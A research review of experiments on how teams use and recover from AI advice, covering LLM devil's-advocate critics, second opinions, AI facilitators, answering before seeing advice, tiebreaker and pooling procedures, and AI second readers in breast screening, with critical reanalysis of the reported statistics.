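Groups sometimes settle on an AI's wrong answer because nobody objects, so one remedy is to assign somebody to object. This devil's advocate makes the group hear the case against its favoured answer, which may also encourage members who already had doubts. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that one person challenging a majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. But she doubts that someone who is only playing a part can do this well.

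### Pretended and real disagreement

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case with three others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some sessions the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were the same in both cases, but people who faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with thoughts that supported their original view.

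A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), examined the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter again worked better than a devil's advocate, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement within a group was better than a devil's advocate at preventing members from seeking only information that supported their first choice. But the two may work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three were less inclined to keep investing in a losing option when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

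Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* reports a 2014 study in which people assigned to criticise others felt that their own place in the group was under threat. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) proposes AI critics partly because an AI has no such place to lose. But an AI told to disagree is no more sincere than a person in the same role.

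### A critic in the chatroom

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critics on the crime-prediction task, where groups had earlier followed wrong advice more often than individuals. The 350 participants finished the experiment in 110 groups of three and 10 pairs. Each person made a private prediction, saw the AI's, discussed the defendant by text chat and made a final prediction. The majority's prediction became the group's decision, whereas groups in the earlier experiment had to reach a consensus.

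The researchers gave the AI, RiskComp, a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten adult offences from its training data. Among the defendants the groups judged, RiskComp was right on 37.5% of those inside the blind spot and 62.5% of those outside it. Participants had no warning of the blind spot, because none of the eight practice cases came from it and RiskComp was right on six of them. Each group then judged eight defendants, two of them from the blind spot, so RiskComp was right on about 56% overall.

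| Condition | Groups | What the critic did |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 24 | – |
| One-off critic of the AI | 28 | Posted three short objections to the AI's prediction at the start |
| One-off critic of the majority | 23 | Posted three short objections to the prediction most members had made |
| Interactive critic of the AI | 28 | Challenged members who sided with the AI, throughout the discussion |
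| Interactive critic of the majority | 17 | Challenged members who sided with the initial majority, throughout the discussion |

All the critics ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. After every message, an interactive critic first classified the message's intent as analysis of the case, a question to the group or neither. If the message was analysis, the critic then classified whether it supported the prediction the critic had to oppose. The critic replied only if it did, writing one or two sentences with the whole discussion so far as context.

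Suppose RiskComp predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The interactive critic of the AI would handle these invented messages as follows:

| Message | Intent | Stance | Critic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He has a long record, so he'll do it again." | Analysis | Agrees with the AI | Challenges the reasoning |
| "Those offences are old. I doubt it." | Analysis | Disagrees with the AI | None |
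| "What does everyone else think?" | Question | – | None |

The critic therefore questioned bad arguments for the AI's prediction but not bad arguments against it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Because there were only two possible predictions, the critic of the majority argued against the AI when most members agreed with the AI, and for the AI when most disagreed. This inconsistency could explain why the critic made no significant difference to how well groups used the AI's advice. Chiang and colleagues suggest instead that its arguments were unpersuasive or that it lowered members' confidence.

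### What the critics changed

To account for some groups having harder cases, the researchers compared each group's accuracy on a defendant with the average for all groups that judged the same defendant, and divided the difference by the standard deviation. Only the interactive critic of the AI significantly raised this standardized accuracy, by 0.135 compared with having no critic (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269).

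That is a small improvement. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is at most about 0.5, so 0.135 standard deviations is at most roughly 7 percentage points, or one more right answer for every two groups. The evidence is also weak. The interval barely excludes zero (p = 0.047), and because the researchers tested four critics, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

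No critic significantly changed how often groups followed wrong AI advice. Groups followed it somewhat less often with interactive critics than with one-off critics, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

The gain in accuracy came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, and even there it was not significant by itself (0.122, interval −0.009 to 0.254). In the blind spot, where groups most needed to question the AI, those with an interactive critic tended to follow wrong advice less often, but the effect was unreliable. The experiment was unlikely to settle the question, because the 28 groups with the interactive critic of the AI would have received wrong advice about blind-spot defendants only about 35 times.

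Groups with the one-off critic of the AI followed *correct* advice slightly more often than groups with no critic (p = 0.062). If this difference is not due to chance, the critic's objections may have been so weak that they made the AI look better. Nemeth's devil's advocates had a similar effect, leading people to defend their original view.

### Why higher accuracy is not less over-reliance

As with explanations, a team can become more accurate by accepting more correct advice, even if it also misses more of the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, some participants saw only an AI's overall advice, while others also saw the separate result for each type of input and a written explanation.

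| Share of all trials | Overall advice only | With separate results and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |

Overall accuracy, the sum of the first two rows, rose from about 62% to 67%. People followed wrong advice more often, but they also followed right advice more often, and that gain was larger than the loss.

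Chiang and colleagues reported results for right and wrong advice separately, so the same thing could not have gone unnoticed in the critic experiment. The interactive critic may have reduced over-reliance a little, but the rise in accuracy doesn't establish that it did. They describe the rise as an increase in "appropriate reliance", which is correct only because they use that term for overall accuracy.

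### Better answers, unhappier groups

Groups with the interactive critic of the AI were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. Their ratings averaged 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 in groups with the one-off critic of the AI. They also found what their teammates told them less useful, rating it 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no critic.

Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the constant arguing. These groups had the longest discussions, and their members wrote about 200 more words than members of groups with no critic. Some of the lower confidence may also have been justified, because predicting crime from eight facts is hard and the AI was right barely more than half the time. If an organisation had asked its staff which critic they liked and chosen that one, it would probably have rejected the critic that helped most.

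The chat logs contain both useful and irritating interventions. One interactive critic pointed out that a defendant was 21, after the discussion had implied that the defendant was a juvenile. Others invited quiet members to speak, although they hadn't been programmed to. But critics also repeated themselves, asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and replied so slowly that the conversation had moved on. One member wrote "Let the devil dance by its own", suggesting that the team ignore the critic.

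A current model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but it might also argue more persuasively against correct advice. The GPT-3.5 results therefore don't show whether a stronger critic would help more overall. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) doesn't isolate the effect of a critic, because its AI facilitator did several other things besides playing devil's advocate.

### When the doubter is the junior member

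Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous and had equal standing, but at work the person who notices a problem may be junior to everyone else. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 12 groups of four in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could supposedly decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups chose whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

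Each group did one task without AI and one with a GPT-4o critic that questioned the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when their group had the critic. Their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt to disagree, rose from 3.67 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.624). One junior said of the critic, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." A senior found the critic useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

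Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report on 24 groups. In half of them, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The AI kept adding its own counterarguments so that the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. In *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), an earlier description of this system, the designers had expected it to make juniors feel safer. An anonymous manuscript of the 24-group study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the ratings:

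| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the AI pass on their objections anonymously made juniors feel less safe and less satisfied. They had hoped the AI would get their views heard, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors could not defend an objection as their own without giving up their anonymity.

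The 24-group study probably doesn't independently confirm the 12-group results, because it seems to include the same groups. Juniors' average safety rating with AI counterarguments is 4.08 in both studies, with the same standard deviation, and some interview quotations are nearly identical. If the groups do overlap, the juniors who could send private objections started with an average safety rating of about 4.83, so their rating fell by more than the table suggests.

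The published abstract also states that private messaging increased juniors' participation, but the manuscript contains little evidence for this. Juniors typed more characters (an average of 709, compared with 578 without AI) but did not send more messages, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

These experiments can't show that a critic improves decisions, because the tasks had no right answer and the groups had no AI advice to check. The seniors' preferred option won 80% of the time. The results suggest that a critic can make a lone doubter more comfortable with a discussion without changing its outcome. A member who has found a real error in an AI's advice may do better to raise it personally than to let another AI pass it on.

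### Asking someone else

Unlike a devil's advocate, a second opinion can agree with the AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments with people working alone. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. The researchers did not record participants' initial answers, so over-reliance here means any agreement with wrong advice.

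In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another crowdworker's answer beside the AI's. The researchers varied how often that answer agreed with the AI, from about 77% of the time to 30%. At every level of agreement, second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

People trusted the AI less when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. This happened even when the adviser was very poor. A worker who agreed with this AI on only 6 of 20 reviews could have been right on at most 11. Yet people who saw answers from such workers were more confident in their own correct decisions than people who saw no second opinion.

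In their second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. They used the same set of answers as before, and the supposed source made no measurable difference to how people relied on the main AI. In two of the four versions, people who saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who didn't.

In the third experiment, with 336 participants, those offered second opinions had to ask for them, and only about a third ever did. As a group, people with this option still rejected more of the AI's right advice than people without it, and they did not follow significantly less of its wrong advice. Results were more encouraging for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. They followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option,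 and did not reject significantly more right advice. But their accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), and the researchers identified this group only after looking through the data. People who ask may also be more careful in ways that matching by age, education and similar traits doesn't capture.

People were only slightly more likely to ask for a second opinion when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In the group whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, those who asked at least once did so on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Second opinions on request would be much more useful than constant ones if people asked mainly when the AI was wrong.

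The participants' speed is a serious weakness in these experiments. Each review was at least 280 words, so 20 reviews came to at least 5,600 words, but the typical participant in the first experiment finished everything in under three minutes. That would require reading nearly 2,000 words a minute. Most people must have skimmed or skipped the reviews, and they would then have used a second opinion as a shortcut. A team that had read the material might use one quite differently.

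Lu and colleagues suggest that giving reasons with a second opinion would help people work out who is right. This is plausible, but extra reasoning doesn't always help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to an AI's advice did not significantly change people's accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

Showing people an AI's second choice may help mainly when its first choice was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items where a model had low confidence. When the model's first choice was right, people who saw its two most likely answers did 17.4 percentage points better than people without help. When the first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

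### When an objection is worth the trouble

A critic or second opinion can cost a team right answers as well as save it from wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *w* the extra share of wrong advice that the team rejects because of the objections, and *r* the extra share of right advice that it rejects. On a task with two options, accuracy rises only if

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*

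In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, second opinions that mostly agreed with the AI reduced over-reliance by 12.0 points and raised under-reliance by 6.1. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, the drop in over-reliance improved accuracy by 0.25 × 12.0, or 3.0 points, while the rise in under-reliance lowered it by 0.75 × 6.1, or 4.6 points. At those rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the drop in over-reliance would have to be more than nine times the rise in under-reliance.

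So as AIs improve, indiscriminate objections become harder to justify on accuracy alone. They can still be worthwhile where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the second opinions would prevent about twice as much harm as they caused, even with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that an objection changes the team's answer directly, but it could instead lead the team to check the answer. On a task where the team can demonstrate the right answer, such as a sum, checking a false objection would take only a minute. Critics should therefore be more useful on such tasks than in predicting crime, the only task that Chiang and colleagues tested.

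A critic would also be more useful if it objected more often when the AI was likely to be wrong. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling it about the AI's training data, and Lu and colleagues suggest showing second opinions only when the AI is unsure. In the crime-prediction experiment, a one-off critic asked one group, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" It was a good question, but neither the critic nor the group knew which defendants the researchers had left out of the data.

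## Which procedures help a team pool what it knows?

A critic can argue only from the facts it has. Often a group member knows a fact that would expose an error but hasn't mentioned it, and a facilitator can try to draw it out. A team can also collect people's answers before anyone sees the AI's, so that one wrong answer doesn't influence all the others.

### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

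Córdova, Chiang and colleagues tested AI facilitation in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (November 2026). They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile task, in which each group used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Everyone knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others didn't.

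| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen only by member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen only by member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seen only by member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member saw three exceptional ratings for a different option, so from their own information member 1 would choose A, member 2 would choose B and member 3 would choose C. A had a fourth exceptional rating that put it ahead of B and C, but only member 3, who had reason to prefer C, knew about it.

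The facilitator ran on GPT-5. When someone posted a message, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help. A summary scored higher when the group was discussing several things at once or repeating itself. A nudge scored higher when one or two people dominated or someone had gone quiet. An opposing argument scored higher when everyone agreed quickly without considering alternatives. An intervention scored lower if the facilitator had recently used it. If the top score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words, which the system discarded if anyone had posted in the meantime.

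The facilitator could therefore choose what to do based on the conversation, without seeing any candidate's ratings. It did have information about which kinds of rating a member held privately, such as teaching or funding. In a real meeting, a facilitator often wouldn't know who has which facts.

Some groups had a shared facilitator whose messages everyone saw. In others, each member had a private one.

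| | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts about that candidate that members disclosed (average) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of facts everyone had, compared with no facilitator | – | 52% less | 38% less |

Private facilitation roughly halved the repetition of known facts, after adjusting for how much each group said, but did not reliably increase disclosure. Shared facilitation reliably increased disclosure, but its effect on repetition could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The two versions did not differ reliably on either measure, so it is too early to say that they work in different ways. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some who had a private one wished that everyone could see the same messages.

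The measure of success was strict, since a group failed if two members chose A and the third chose B. Facilitation made unanimous votes much more common. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply that 23 of the 46 groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 with private facilitation and 38 with shared facilitation. Among the unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitation and 68% with shared facilitation. The facilitator seems to have helped mainly by bringing more groups to agreement, and most of the additional agreements were on the right candidate. But unanimous votes for a wrong candidate also rose, from 8 groups without a facilitator to 11 with private facilitation and 12 with shared facilitation.

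### More facts, but no better decisions

In an earlier and larger experiment, groups shared more facts without making better decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,475 people and 281 groups. The five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and some had a sixth person as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

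Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator (p < 0.001). All five members contributed at least one fact in 61% of groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. The AI may have achieved this by calling on people directly, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

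| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.42), so the extra sharing produced no detectable improvement. For the second row, the researchers added a point for each advantage a group mentioned and subtracted one for each drawback. By that count, 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator had mentioned enough to pick the best city, but only 23% picked it. The main obstacle was that groups gave more weight to facts about Myloria, the city that looked best from every member's own information, than to facts about the other two.

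That shared starting preference may explain why Alsobay and colleagues found no benefit where Córdova and colleagues did. The hiring groups started out divided, and one member already had reason to prefer the right candidate. They could also settle the question by counting, whereas the city groups had to decide how much friendly residents mattered compared with humid weather. Because Alsobay and colleagues counted a majority as the group's choice, a facilitator couldn't raise the score just by winning over the last dissenter. The facilitators also differed. GPT-4o followed a fixed schedule and wasn't instructed to argue against an early consensus.

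Neither experiment tested recovery from wrong AI advice, because no group received an AI's answer that it could accept or reject. The city experiment is probably the closer guide, because wrong advice that everyone has read would tend to leave the whole group leaning towards the same wrong answer, as the city groups did. A facilitator might then bring out more facts without changing the decision. A facilitator should help more when the advice has split the group and one member knows a fact that can settle the question.

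Facilitation helps with the noticing step of recovery because it gives a quiet member who has spotted a problem a chance to mention it. It didn't lead groups to send more messages in either experiment, but participants in the city experiment found the AI facilitator more distracting than a human one. A more serious drawback is that a facilitator may help a group unite behind the AI's mistake.

### Answering before the advice appears

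AI advice can also stop people from looking for facts they could contribute. *Does AI crowd out context*, research from INSEAD, reports that radiologists relied less on patients' clinical histories when they had an AI's prediction. Some reduction made sense because the prediction was informative, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times the benchmark the researchers calculated. The radiologists stayed engaged but turned their attention elsewhere. If the history contained something the AI had missed, they were less likely to use it.

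A simple remedy is for everyone to record an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Those who received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and they were better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw it from the start. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found a less useful effect among veterinary radiologists, who agreed with the AI less often after recording a provisional answer, whether or not the AI was right.

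*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found no overall advantage in answering before consulting the AI, a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who consulted it from the start earned 85% of the available marks and those who answered first earned 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI first was reliably better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored about 87% and clinicians without it 75%, so anything that led clinicians to follow the AI more closely would probably have raised their marks.

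In the trial, the AI was also more likely to repeat a clinician's diagnoses when it had seen them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the clinician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. If a team tells a chatbot its tentative answer, the chatbot may therefore repeat the team's mistake. Because an AI's agreement can make a team more likely to keep a wrong answer, as it seemed to in the trivia tournament, teams should ask the AI without telling it what they think.

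Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had first made their own estimates still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and gave its advice more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible when both estimates are equally good, but it carries half of a large AI error into the final answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people who spent longer forming their own view were less likely to change it. The study didn't assign anyone to take longer, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

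An initial answer helps a team notice an error because it puts any disagreement with the AI on record. Members can also look back at who was right and adjust how they use the AI. But answering first takes time, and the team misses some good advice. In the trial, clinicians who answered first took about a minute longer on cases that averaged ten to eleven minutes, though this could be due to chance. Delay can matter more in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed recommendations on questions such as whether an injured patient needed a blood transfusion. In about a third of cases, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

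### Combining answers without showing them

A team can keep the AI's answer hidden from the people judging the case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues argue that the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides, depends on the person telling right advice from wrong, which people mostly can't do. They propose that a person and an AI answer separately. If the two agree, the team accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. On a question with two options, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, without needing the second person every time.

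The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it did about 12 points worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong. Applying the paper's average rates to 100 cases shows how both can be true:

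| First answers | Cases | Right in the end with AI advice | Right in the end with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, so they missed many chances to correct a mistake but were protected when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no answer of their own to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. They also sided with it in 53% of those where it was wrong, probably because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

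The procedure therefore reduces under-reliance but lets more of the AI's errors through. At these rates, it beats AI advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI alone would also have got 77 of the 100 cases right, although results varied between datasets. The ten cases in which both were wrong never reach a tiebreaker, because the team stops once the two agree.

A disagreement alerts the team to a possible error, and the tiebreaker may correct the result, but nobody has to find out what went wrong. The procedure needs a second person in roughly 20% to 50% of cases. This makes the comparison with AI advice somewhat unfair, since the advised person worked alone, and two people who had both seen the advice might have done better. With a weak tiebreaker, the procedure was less accurate than AI advice, so Berger and colleagues suggest giving the job to senior staff.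 *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found the procedure up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people alone, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

People make some of the same mistakes even when they can't see the AI's answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses by vote in simulated committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%, compared with the 75.6% expected for committees if individuals' errors had been independent. People who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors and gained more from voting. Shared advice can therefore make a group's mistakes more varied if it removes the ones most people would otherwise have made.

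### Combined diagnoses

Voting is harder when there are thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled open-ended diagnoses from doctors and AIs on 2,133 written cases. Each doctor or AI listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Software matched different names for the same condition, then scored each diagnosis as 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for its source's past accuracy.

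Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a pulmonary embolism second, while an equally weighted AI lists the embolism first and heart failure second. If a first place scores 1 point and a second place 0.5, the embolism heads the combined list with 1.5 points, followed by pneumonia with 1 and heart failure with 0.5.

Barnett and colleagues had already shown, in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), that pooled independent diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than those of individual physicians. Zöller and colleagues found that adding an AI to a group of doctors usually improved the group's diagnoses. Adding even one doctor also improved on the diagnoses of each of the five AIs, although four of the AIs were better than the average doctor. Combining them helped because doctors and AIs made different mistakes. When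 an AI left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a pooled list from five doctors included it 55% to 65% of the time. The AIs agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, so adding a second AI protects against an AI's errors less well than adding a person.

The AIs were early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which missed the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Current models presumably miss fewer, so doctors would have less to add. The cases came from an online platform that may favour instructive examples, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit for clinics. Pooling can correct a result without anyone noticing that the AI was wrong, so it does little to help a team understand the error. It also requires several doctors' time, past cases with known answers to set the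 weights, and a standard vocabulary for matching answers.

### Independent readers in breast screening

In UK breast screening, two readers usually assess each scan independently, and others arbitrate if they disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested an AI in place of the second reader. According to the abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, the study covered past scans from 50,000 women, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. Combining a human reader with the AI performed no worse than using two human readers, within a 5% margin, and reduced the overall workload. But it required arbitration more often, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.

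Arbitration corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but it also overruled 93 correct alarms. Some of the women in those cases were not diagnosed with cancer until after that screening round.

A team can also do its normal reading first, then recheck only the scans the AI flags. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 scans for an additional look. Readers called back 55 women and found 11 additional cancers, which works out to about 122 extra readings per cancer, or roughly two hours' work at a minute per scan. This procedure catches cancers that readers miss, but it doesn't help when the AI fails to flag a cancer that a reader has already found.

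Teams can also combine independent answers with discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a procedure in which two radiologists record their findings without seeing the AI's result. They see it only at a consensus meeting with the programme director, where they can ask why the three readings differ.

### When to explain, and how much

An explanation can help a team find out what is wrong, a step that voting skips. But the 93 overruled cancers show how a flawed explanation can undo good advice. The AI marked the area of the scan it rated as suspicious. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's true location, the AI had marked only the wrong place. The arbitrators had some reason to dismiss an alarm about healthy tissue, even though the woman did have cancer. But they also overruled the AI in 24 cases where it had marked only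 the cancer, so wrong marks weren't the only problem.

Longer or more persuasive explanations do not reliably help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either incomes or whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in every condition. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did, and explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

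Adding detail to AI advice can have different effects depending on the kind of detail. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the AI's overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw its separate result for each type of input. Showing the separate results reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, but the explanations had no measurable effect of this kind. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations left reliance fairly steady, while showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing confidence can help only if the scores are informative, and they did not appear to be when trivia teams compared two AIs.

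Case-specific explanations can also make people decide too quickly. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that when the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with case-specific explanations and 85.3% with more general ones. When the AI was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Physicians trusted the AI faster with case-specific explanations, whether or not it was right.

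These results favour showing the team a short explanation that points to something they can check, after members have recorded their own answers. Reading it is then most likely to help when the AI disagrees with them. A mistake that the team and the AI share is still hard to catch, because somebody would have to check the explanation even though everyone already agreed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that people often gave explanations little attention, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own answer.
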